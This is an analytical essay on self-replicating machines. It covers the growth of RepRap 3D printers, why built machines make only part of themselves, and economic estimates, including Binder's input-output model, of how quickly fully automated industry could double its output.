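This result is only approximate, because October 2009 was 21 months after the start of 2008. That leaves nine months between the estimates, which gives a doubling time of less than 11 months. The estimates are also partly guesses. The team took minimum figures of 2,000 and 3,000 machines from sales of electronics kits, then added an allowance for people who built their own electronics. The minimum figures alone would give a doubling time of about 20 months over a full year. None of the figures accounts for printers that were broken or unused.

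A bigger problem is that the totals include "RepStraps", the community's name for printers that can make RepRap parts but not many of their own. Companies such as MakerBot in the United States and Bits From Bytes in Britain sold kits for RepStraps with laser-cut frames. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of the 4,500 machines had come from another RepRap.

The 14-month doubling time therefore reflects how fast the hobby grew rather than how fast a printer can copy itself. Sells estimated that one copying cycle takes about a week, and the actual population took about 60 times as long to double. If every machine had made a copy each week, the four machines of early 2008 would have become more than four million in 20 weeks.

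Little of the early growth came from copying, according to Sells's thesis. He estimated that over 1,000 Darwins existed by January 2009, less than eight months after the first copy. He attributed this largely to a company that sold kits, and wrote that geometric growth through replication "has yet to happen".

The community was growing faster at that point. An increase from 1,000 machines in January 2009 to 2,500 in October gives a doubling time of about seven months. Erik de Bruijn, then a master's student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, reported a similar figure of six months in *On the Viability of the Open Source Development Model* (2010), and thought that at this rate RepRap could overtake the established 3D printer industry. But if the population had kept doubling every six months, the 4,500 machines of mid-2010 would have become more than 70 million by mid-2017. Goudswaard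 and colleagues cite an estimate for 2017 in the hundreds of thousands. If that means 200,000, the average doubling time since 2010 was about 15 months. A year earlier, a commenter on Hackaday's article had guessed only a few tens of thousands.

De Bruijn's survey is more useful as evidence about design, because it shows that many owners were improving the machine. From 386 responses, he estimated that the community was putting in as much work as 145 to 182 full-time employees and had spent between $382,000 and $478,000 on innovation. These totals may be too high, since enthusiasts were probably the most likely to respond. Community members modified hardware more often than software, and thought that others would find the hardware changes easier to reproduce.

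### Why most owners didn't make copies

Hackaday's article is by a RepRap enthusiast who nonetheless thought the project's founding idea was wrong. Its explanation is that owners used their printers to make things they wanted, or spent the time keeping them running, instead of making more printers. Some did print parts for another printer, but usually to build themselves an improved model.

Bowyer had correctly predicted that the price of printed parts would fall towards the cost of the plastic. A set for a Prusa Mendel cost about $120 in 2012 and $40 to $60 in 2014, and the price later fell to $10 to $20. This helped buyers but removed the reason to sell. If a set takes 20 hours to print, a seller who charges $20 makes a dollar an hour before paying for plastic and repairs.

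Factories could make a whole printer for less than an owner would pay for a single set of parts. Even Bowyer's free printed parts would have made little difference, since nearly all the cost was in the motors, electronics and other parts the printer couldn't make.

Many customers also didn't want to build a printer. In a community survey in P2P Foundation's *3D Printing Community and Emerging Practices of Peer Production*, users asked for machines that were more reliable, easier to assemble and ready to use. Hackaday notes that people paid $1,200 to $2,500 for finished printers that couldn't copy themselves when they could have built a RepRap for about $500. These buyers paid more to avoid the assembly work that Bowyer had assigned to people.

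Some companies also stopped sharing their designs. MakerBot had begun with open designs based on RepRap, but in 2012 it kept the hardware design of its Replicator 2 private. Bowyer had dismissed such companies a year earlier on the RepRap website, arguing that closing a design made the machine "sterile". He expected RepRaps to outnumber all other printers because any printer could make parts for a RepRap, but a RepRap would never make a closed printer. His reasoning assumed that owners would do the copying, but closed printers can also multiply if a factory keeps making them.

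### The market in 2025 and 2026

Factory-made printers now dominate. The market research firm CONTEXT classes printers under $2,500 as "entry-level", and its *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* reports that Chinese companies shipped over 90% of these in 2025. Bambu Lab alone had 37% of the market. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 39% higher than a year earlier. Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic accounted for 88% of them.

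China exported 3.62 million 3D printers in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *国产消费级3D打印，拿下全球9成份额* (2026). At that rate, it takes less than six hours to export 4,500 machines, the RepRap project's estimate for the whole world in 2010. Exports were 90% higher than a year earlier. If that growth continued, they would double in about 13 months, roughly as fast as the RepRap population did in 2009 and 2010. Exports per half-year aren't the same as a population of machines, but the comparison shows that rapid exponential growth isn't evidence of self-copying, because ordinary factories can achieve it too as long as demand keeps growing.

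财联社 attributes the low prices largely to Chinese suppliers. An industry source told it that China makes nearly all the structural materials for consumer printers and most of the main control chips. Chinese industry as a whole therefore has high closure of parts, although the individual printer makes none of its own.

Průša's company, Prusa Research, has long used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts for new ones. Its Core One, announced in late 2024, combines printed parts with a steel frame, motors and electronics. Builders of Voron printers, a family of open designs, also commonly print their own plastic parts or get them from other owners. This is the same kind of assisted copying as in 2008, but Prusa Research organises its own production and its employees do most of the work.

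China also has thousands of "print farms", businesses that use many consumer printers to make goods. 财联社 cites an incomplete count of about 300,000 machines, with 15,000 at the largest known operator. When orders exceed capacity, the farms add machines. They resemble the workshops Bowyer imagined, where the number of printers and their output both grow, except that the farms' new printers come from a factory.

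### Copying or open design?

A Hackaday writer concludes that RepRap succeeded because people copied its designs, not because printers copied themselves. The writer claims from personal experience that hardly any owners printed another printer, but admits in the comments to knowing of no good survey. Some readers disagreed, including one who had built about a dozen printers from parts printed at home. De Bruijn also writes on his RepRap user page that he built two Darwins and a small Mendel, making the parts for the later machines on the earlier ones.

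Copying parts probably mattered most at the beginning. The reader with a dozen printers recalled that around 2008, the only way to buy a set of plastic parts was to have it printed professionally for over $1,000. Commercial 3D printers cost about €30,000 before RepRap, according to the project. Owners who printed parts for others made it much cheaper for newcomers to build a printer. Once factories and kit sellers could supply parts for a few dollars, being able to print them mattered little.

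Open design had a more lasting effect. Volunteers in several countries could test and improve the machine without permission. Bowyer told 3DSourced that he and Sells were the only people being paid to try out parts for it. The published plans also let companies start selling kits within months of the first copy. De Bruijn's survey supports this explanation, because owners were making and sharing changes on a scale that a small university team could not have paid for.

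Open design was only one reason cheap 3D printers spread. The main patent on this method of printing, which the American company Stratasys had filed in 1989, expired in 2009, just as companies were beginning to sell cheap machines. Motors and electronics were also becoming cheaper. The largest sales came later, from companies that didn't need to let customers copy their products. In his 2006 talk, Bowyer called the domestic chicken the most successful of all birds because people find it useful enough to breed. Most cheap 3D printers have never printed a part for another printer, but they too have multiplied because people find them useful.

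## Why every built machine has copied only part of itself

A standard RepRap prints about half of its parts at best, not counting fasteners, and the laboratory robots make none of theirs. There are five plausible explanations:

- The last few parts need the most machinery.
- Copies have to stay accurate over many generations.
- General-purpose machines are slower than specialised ones.
- Assembly and repair have needed human sight, touch and judgement.
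- Hardly anyone has paid for closure.

All five explanations may be true, but they have different implications for AI-run industry. If the main problem was a shortage of skilled workers, cheap AI labour would solve it. If it was the amount of equipment needed to make a microchip, AI labour would help build that equipment but wouldn't make it fit inside a small machine.

### The last few parts need the most machinery

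A microchip weighs a few grams at most, but the plant that makes it is among the most expensive kinds of factory. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical plant, which has 1,200 production tools costing millions of dollars each and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. It takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build and costs about $10 billion. Newer plants cost more. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC plans to spend $22.6 billion in Texas, including $14 billion on tools and equipment, according to a company filing reported in Downing (2026), *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Construction would run from 2027 to 2031, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026). Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts the cost of the Terafab, Elon Musk's proposed chip plant in Texas, at $55 billion or more.

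Machines make up most of the cost of a chip plant. Quartz (2026) puts their share at 70 to 80%, although it is 62% in TSMC's plan and 65% at a Samsung plant in Texas. The most advanced plants allow no more than ten tiny particles in a cubic metre of air, and the strictest standard limits floor vibration to about three thousandths of a millimetre per second. An average plant uses 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day. A large one can draw 100 megawatts, almost 60 times as much as NASA's entire lunar seed factory would need.

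The machines that print the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The newest type costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Each weighs about 150 tons, more than NASA's 100-ton seed. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and Winston, a newsletter writer, says each of the hardest parts has only one qualified supplier. The suppliers have their own factories, full of machines that contain chips. To make modern chips without outside help, a small factory would have to copy all of this as well.

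The space probe that Borgue and Hein designed to weigh less than 100 kg faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The smallest printers that extrude metal weigh under 20 kg, so one could fit. But printers that make solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kg, and the probe would have to copy such a printer as well as carry it, so their design brings its chips from Earth.

The University of Bristol's experiments with RepRaps also fit this explanation. A cutting tool helped the students' last machine, Bertha, reach a self-made share of 73% by part count. But Goudswaard and colleagues point out that each new ability also makes a machine more complex and therefore harder to copy, so they suspect that printing with conductive inks may not increase the self-made share at all.

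These figures somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, however. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) gives ASML's gross margin as 57.5%, so production costs are less than half of what customers pay. A replicating factory also doesn't need the best chips. According to Quartz, a chip plant cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and $14 billion by 2015. A factory that could manage with 1970s-level chips would need far less equipment, which is why Metzger and colleagues planned to start with crude chips.

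One chip plant can also serve many factories, so a large group of machines could share one even though a single small machine couldn't have its own. Freitas and Merkle consider a chip-making machine that weighs several tons, contains a few ounces of chips and produces one chip a minute. If each chip weighs a gram, the machine needs only a few hours to make the chips for a copy of itself, though it can't make the rest of the copy. Metzger and colleagues therefore suggest that a single laboratory could supply chips to every site on the Moon.

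### How imports limit growth

Until a group of machines has its own chip plant, it has to import chips, and its growth depends on the supply. The following example is illustrative. A 100-ton factory makes 96% of its own mass and copies itself once a year, as does every copy. Each new factory needs 4 tons of imported parts. Ten doublings produce 1,023 new factories, which need

4 × 1,023 = 4,092 tons

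of imports. Of this, 2,048 tons must arrive in the last year, when 512 factories each build another.

Now suppose that suppliers can deliver only 4 tons a year. The number of new factories each year is the smaller of the number of existing factories and the number that the available imports can supply. Four tons is enough for one new factory, so the total grows by one a year.

| End of year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year | Factories with 4 tons of imports a year |
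|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 tons | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 tons | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 tons | 11 |

If the factories made 99% of their mass, their number would grow faster, but still linearly. Each copy would need only 1 ton of imports, so the same 4 tons a year would allow four new factories a year, and there would be 36 after ten years. Only a rising supply of imports or full closure can keep growth exponential.

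Wear tightens the limit. If imported parts last ten years on average, each factory needs 0.4 tons of replacements a year. Replacements for ten factories would use up the entire 4 tons, so the population could never grow beyond ten.

If the supply of imports grows, the number of factories eventually grows at the same rate. If the supply started at 4 tons a year and rose by 30% annually, there would be about 44 factories after ten years. Their number would eventually double every 2.6 years, even though each factory can copy itself in one year.

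Tom's Hardware reports that ASML shipped 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at about 65 machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand, and that the company was trying to find more capacity for 2028.

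Chip production can grow faster than the number of EUV machines, because ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use. Ars Technica reports that a change the leading chipmakers have agreed on could raise the output of the newest type by 40%. But a one-time gain of 40% equals less than a year and a half of growth at 30% a year. An industry that needed twice as many advanced chips every year would soon have to build these machines faster or use fewer of them per chip.

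### Accuracy over many generations

A machine that merely copies its own shape passes on its errors and adds new ones. If the first machine is accurate to 0.1 mm and each copy is 10% less accurate than its parent, the error after 20 generations is 0.67 mm, which would ruin most gears and bearings.

Machine tools have avoided this problem for about two centuries. Toolmakers have used less accurate tools to make more accurate ones, with methods such as these:

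- **Fitting three plates together.** A toolmaker rubs two metal plates against each other and scrapes off the high spots until they touch everywhere. They may still be curved, with a bulge in one fitting a hollow in the other, so the toolmaker adds a third plate and fits each one to both of the others. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the heights of the bulges, with hollows counted as negative, then *a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0. This is possible only if all three are zero. Turning the plates between fittings also removes any twist.
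- **Averaging.** A long nut touches many turns of a screw at once, so small errors in individual turns partly cancel out. A lathe that uses this nut to guide its cutting tool can make a more even screw than its own.
- **Scaling movements down.** If a cutting tool rests on a wedge that rises 1 mm in every 100 mm, an error of 0.1 mm in the wedge's position moves the tool by only 0.001 mm.
- **Measuring and correcting.** A worker makes a part slightly too large, measures it and removes the excess.

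Measuring can stop errors from building up altogether. Suppose that each copy would be 10% less accurate than its parent, as before, but that the builder removes 90% of the error and introduces a measuring error of 0.01 mm. Then

new error = 0.1 × 1.1 × old error + 0.01 mm

If the first machine has an error of 0.1 mm, the first copy has an error of 0.021 mm, and the error in later copies soon settles at about 0.011 mm. It would settle there even if the first machine were much worse. In the long run, accuracy depends on the measuring instruments and how carefully the builder uses them.

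RepRap owners work this way when they adjust a new printer with screws and bought callipers. Suthakorn's robot avoided most of the problem because magnets and shaped blocks aligned its parts. Goudswaard and colleagues describe a related idea called digital matter, in which a machine builds with standard pieces instead of continuous material. In theory, the pieces can settle into place more accurately than the machine can position them, much as toy bricks line up when a child presses them together.

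Loss of accuracy can't be the main reason machines have copied only part of themselves, because none has gone through enough generations without human help for small errors to limit copying. But accuracy helps explain which parts designers import. The NASA team expected to bring ball bearings and precision instruments from Earth, and a factory that makes its own instruments also needs the equipment and skill to check them.

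### General machines are slower than specialised ones

A machine that makes many kinds of part usually makes each of them slowly. A 3D printer, for example, lays down material a little at a time. Ellery considers this slowness the main limitation of 3D printing and thinks it has kept the technology from growing beyond prototypes. A mould shapes a whole part at once, but it can make only one kind.

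Whether to print a part or mould it depends on how many the factory needs. Suppose a printer takes an hour to make a bracket, while a moulding machine takes a few seconds but needs a mould that takes 500 hours to make. For ten brackets, printing is much faster. Beyond about 500, moulding is faster, and for 100,000 it saves nearly all the time that printing would take. A self-copying machine therefore has the greatest advantage when there are few copies, and specialised equipment becomes a better way to make more of them as their number grows.

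The Bristol students built the Galen, a RepRap with a fully printed frame, and learned how slow a general machine can be at making large pieces. The prints also often failed, so the next team cut the frame from fibreboard. The machine no longer printed its whole frame, but the new frame was stiffer and cheaper. The factories that later took over the RepRap's market specialised even further.

Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, achieved high closure with specialised machines. It took in iron ore, coal, limestone and timber, carried materials on 100 miles of internal railway, and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. Freitas and Merkle say it made and assembled nearly 100% of the parts of its cars. This shows that a large site can make nearly everything in a complicated product if each machine has a narrow job. It doesn't show that River Rouge could replicate, because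 the figure leaves out the furnaces and presses that made the cars.

The slowness of general machines is a good explanation of why individual machines don't copy themselves, but it doesn't stop a group of machines, such as a well-equipped machine shop, from copying itself.

### Assembly and repair by people

A lack of human skills can't explain why a particular machine can't make a particular part. RepRap shows this unusually clearly, because its owners supplied sight, touch and judgement, often for free, and the printer still couldn't make its motors or electronics. Suthakorn's robot, by contrast, needed no operator but made no parts.

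It explains much more about groups of machines. In a workshop like the one the NASA report describes in Muncy, Pennsylvania, skilled workers move materials between machines, set up each job and assemble the parts. Apart from the chips, their work is most of what the shop would lack if it had to replicate without people.

Engineers can reduce how much judgement a machine needs by making its surroundings predictable. Ellery notes that automated factories and living cells both work this way. Suthakorn's painted lines served the same purpose. Columbia's budding robots had no such help and needed a person to steer them.

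Repair is harder to make predictable, because machines break down in unplanned places and ways. Metzger and colleagues therefore assume that most machines in their lunar industry are retired when the next generation is ready. This keeps a failed machine from stopping growth, but the industry must replace nearly all of its equipment every two years.

They would also begin with robots under human control. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so the operator would work in a simulation of the site, and the robot would copy the operator's movements as closely as it could. This might work for fitting screws, but as the industry grew, it would need more and more operators on Earth, and their labour would be another import that limits growth.

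### Few people have paid for closure

Nobody has made a large, sustained effort to build a machine that copies all of itself. The demonstration that NASA's team proposed would have cost at most $50 million in 1980 money, and it never received funding. By comparison, the chipmaking-equipment company ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. The fact that nobody has built a complete replicator is therefore weak evidence that one is impossible.

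The Bristol projects suggest that modest efforts could still achieve a lot. Each team had three or four students, a budget of £600 and one academic year, and together the three teams nearly doubled the self-made share. But they did this with easier parts, such as frames and joints. The remaining 27% included the motors and electronics, so keeping up that pace for another three years would be much harder.

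Funding was scarce partly because closure is of little use to customers, as the RepRap's history shows. Goudswaard and colleagues concede that their own machines are arguably not marketable because they have so many cheap competitors. When parts are easy to buy, paying extra to make them is usually wasteful.

This changes when outside supplies are scarce or expensive to transport, as they would be on the Moon. Even on Earth, a shortage of chips or lithography machines can make it worthwhile for a company to produce its own. Lack of demand therefore explains the past better than it predicts what would happen if a fast-growing industry ran short of parts.

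### What cheap AI labour would change

Full automation assumes that machines can do every mental and physical task in production, so assembly and repair would no longer need human hands or judgement. AI software alone would not be enough, because a robot that has to check a magnetic connection also needs suitable sensors. The industry would also have to copy the robots themselves. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, faster manufacturing requires more robots to keep up with assembly, and making them leaves less capacity for making other equipment.

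Cheap AI labour would weaken three of the other obstacles. AI engineers could look for designs that use fewer materials and simpler parts, making closure cheaper to pursue, though customers would still prefer useful products. AI-controlled robots could do the careful measuring and adjusting that keeps tools accurate, if they had the instruments. Chip plants would become cheaper and quicker to build, since labour is part of the cost at every stage, from the construction site to ASML's suppliers. But each plant would still need more than a thousand specialised tools, clean air, ultrapure water and a lot of power.

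Even with very capable AI, specialised machines would keep their advantage, because a mould saves a robot as much time as it saves a person. A single machine that makes all its own parts would probably lose to a group of machines that divide up the work. The world's industry is already such a group, with people doing much of the work. If AI and robots took over that work, industry could grow only as fast as its slowest essential supplier, unless it found a substitute for what that supplier makes.

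## Estimates of how fast AI-run industry could double

The world economy already makes all of its own parts and machines, including chip plants and the equipment inside them, but it can't manufacture workers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that labour is probably the only key input that can't readily grow along with the economy. A company can order twice as many lathes but may not find people to run them. Under full automation, factories would also produce the robots and computers that do the work, so labour could grow with the economy too.

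An automated economy could make all of its own parts, which was in doubt for a RepRap or a lunar seed factory. The main question is therefore how quickly it could make more of itself.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed estimate. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) concludes that fully automated industry could double its output roughly once a year without any other new technology. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because Binder assumes from the start that industry is fully automated.

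### Davidson and Hadshar's rough estimate

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made a simpler estimate in May 2025, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they described as a rough research note. They expect rapid industrial growth to come in three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI systems can advise them and find better ways to run the factory.
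2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the workers and build more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because many different machines make parts for one another.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines, like Drexler's proposed assemblers, build things faster still.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the manual workforce would double as office workers moved into it. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to 10.

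This estimate is probably too high. The gains overlap, since the best firms owe part of their lead to better workers. Extra workers also need machines and materials, and steel output can't rise tenfold without more furnaces. Binder expects much less from better management. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

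For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar calculate a doubling time in two ways. The first divides the value of the equipment and buildings in US manufacturing by the value the sector adds in a year. They give these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but they must mean trillions. Binder puts all private productive capital in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing would hold 20% of that if its capital were $5.4 trillion, but only 0.02% if it were $5.4 billion. The slip doesn't affect the result, because only the ratio matters:

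5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

A table in the note also shows this ratio inverted, as annual output divided by capital, which would give half a year. The ratio in the text is correct.

The 2.1-year figure is the time the sector takes to produce its own value in new equipment if none of that equipment is used in the meantime. If new equipment were used immediately, the stock would double in about 1.4 years (2.1 × 0.69), ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar also adjust for the time it takes to build factories and the cost of robots, which lengthen the doubling time. On the other hand, automated plants could run day and night, and AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

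This method wrongly treats everything manufacturers make, including food and medicines, as new factory equipment. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on.

The second way is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's maker can use existing factories. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would have to keep building new factories and pay for them within one year instead of spreading the cost over ten. Davidson and Hadshar think this raises the doubling time to one or two years, and that cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve it.

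Both methods therefore give a doubling time of about a year, but the note's last paragraph on the subject says that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

### Faster doublings and the comparison with animals

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to take less time, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

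If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and their number would be doubling every six or seven weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate an upper bound on the speed of doubling. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria need only hours, but they wanted examples with brains, since the machines would have to carry out complicated instructions. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

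However, animals have very good feedstock, and a rat's doubling time leaves out the time it took to grow its food. Industry as a whole has to mine and refine its own materials.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether robots would fill the Earth before they could double this fast. They find that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots using 100 watts each, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. They extend the trend in manufacturing costs to that number of robots and get doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall. The last figure is physically absurd, so trends in cost are a poor guide this far beyond the data.

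### Von Neumann's growing economy

Binder combines two older ideas to avoid treating manufacturing as a single factory. One is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

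The other idea is a model of economic growth by von Neumann, published in English in 1945. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an economy can expand if it puts everything it makes back into production.

A made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how the calculation works. Assume that:

- making $1 worth of machines takes $0.50 worth of steel;
- a steelworks needs $2 worth of machines for every $1 of steel it makes per year;
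- a machine factory needs $1 worth of machines for every $1 of machines it makes per year;
- a tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make $100 worth of machines a year, this economy needs $50 worth of steel. The steelworks hold $100 worth of machines and the machine factories another $100. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones, which leaves $80 to add to a stock of $200. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is

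ln 2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.693 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years

If every machine ran for twice as many hours, a stock of $100 would produce $100 of new machines a year. Replacements would still take only $10 of that, because the example assumes that machines wear out with age rather than use. The growth rate would therefore more than double, to 0.9 a year.

With hundreds of industries, the same calculation needs matrices, which are tables of numbers:

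- **A** lists the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- **B** lists the equipment and buildings that it needs per dollar of annual output.
- **D** lists how much of that capital wears out each year.

If x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output goes to supplies, replacements and new capital, and nobody consumes anything. The equation can also be written as

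(I − A − D)⁻¹B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. In this form, 1/g is an eigenvalue, a number for which multiplying x by the matrix changes its size but not its proportions. A theorem about matrices without negative entries guarantees that the largest eigenvalue comes with a mix of industries in which no output is negative. That mix can keep growing at the rate g without any industry running short of supplies. In the steel and machine example, the largest eigenvalue is 2.5 years, so g is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4.

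### The result for the United States

Binder fills the matrices with US government figures for 2017, covering 398 industries. He includes public infrastructure such as roads and water systems, which brings the total capital to about $34 trillion. He adds two industries to replace human labour, one that makes robots and one that supplies computing.

Each robot costs $30,000 in the main estimate. Working around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers and, by Binder's figures, pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

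He gives results for several working schedules. "Emergency utilisation" is the output factories say they could sustain in a national emergency, with extra shifts but some time for maintenance. Continuous running means no plant ever stops. He thinks robot factories would fall between the two.

| What the calculation includes | Working hours | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
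| Free labour | Current | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | Current | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | Emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | Emergency | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | Continuous | 0.95 | 9 months |
| The same, with some output consumed | Emergency | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
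| The same, with some output consumed | Continuous | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

These rates are many times higher than today's because the economy would use more of its output to expand. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Today, extra factories would be of little use without more people to work in them. The fastest-growing economy would make far more machinery and metal and far fewer consumer goods.

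Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and found rates broadly similar to the US rate, except in Ireland and Britain, where he considered the data unreliable. The rate depends moderately on how machines wear out. If wear increased in line with output, the rate would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower with continuous running.

In Binder's detailed calculation, raising the costs of robots and computing tenfold lengthens the doubling time at current working hours from 1.2 years to just over two. These costs therefore matter more than the article suggests, since Binder says even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth.

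A bigger weakness is that each row of the tables averages many products, so a scarce item such as a lithography machine counts as ordinary machinery. Binder also leaves out trade, so he treats imported equipment as if American industry could make it by its usual methods. The tables are good evidence of how much capital it takes to make steel or electricity, but they can hide a shortage of one essential product.

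### Construction delays

New factories produce nothing while they are under construction, and in a fast-growing economy this costs a lot of growth. Binder shows the effect with a simple model. If capital can produce new capital at a rate *a* per year, and each addition starts work after a delay, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × exp(−g × lag)

The exponential term accounts for the fact that the new capital now starting work comes from an earlier, smaller economy. Since g appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial and error. With *a* = 0.8:

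| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 years |
| Six months | 0.59 | 1.17 years |
| Two years | 0.38 | 1.84 years |

Long lags also make other improvements less useful. Raising *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 would halve the doubling time if there were no lag, but with a two-year lag the doubling time would fall by only 30%, from 1.84 years to 1.28.

The lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't need all the materials on the first day. If they use them at a steady rate, the average lag is half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which corresponds to a lag of less than three months. A chip plant that takes four years to build would have a lag of two years.

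Binder gets the 0.59 and 0.95 in his main results by assuming an average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction, and builders already finish many factories that quickly. But he applies it to all kinds of structures, including those that now take much longer to build.

### Ores, oil and consumption

An economy that doubles every year soon needs enormous amounts of metal. Binder agrees that ores will get worse, but estimates that mining is only about 1% of output and argues that even large increases in its cost would therefore do little harm. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

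Copper is the hardest case among the common metals. The average grade of ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Halving the grade means digging up and crushing twice as much rock, so Binder assumes that the equipment needed per ton of copper rises in proportion:

| Size of economy compared with today | Grade of the next ore to be mined | Equipment needed per ton |
|---|---|---|
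| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 times as much |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals rather than concentrated in separate grains that a plant can sort out, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder suggests using aluminium instead. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

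He calculates that worse ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. That seems reasonable for a while, but at 0.59 a year the economy would grow tenfold in four years, and copper would then be close to the point where his cost estimates stop working. We therefore can't tell from the small reduction whether growth could continue at the same speed for a decade.

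Oil would run short sooner. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels, and producers could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer still, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

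Binder therefore expects industry to switch to electricity from solar panels and nuclear plants. At today's costs, he says, the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. His 0.59 allows for this only loosely, by assuming that mines and oil and gas fields need twice as much equipment. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026) calculates the effect more directly. In an economy powered entirely by today's solar panels, the maximum growth rate drops from 1.15 a year to 0.48, a doubling time of 1.4 years. Construction delays would lengthen this, so two years is more realistic than one for an economy that stops using fossil fuels without better technology.

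Consumption also slows growth, since people will want some of the output for themselves. Economists often model the choice between consuming and investing with a formula for the best growth rate:

best rate = (g − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. If η is 1.5 and ρ is 0.1 a year, a maximum rate of 0.95 becomes 0.57, the same as in Binder's calculation for continuous running. In Binder's simpler example, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

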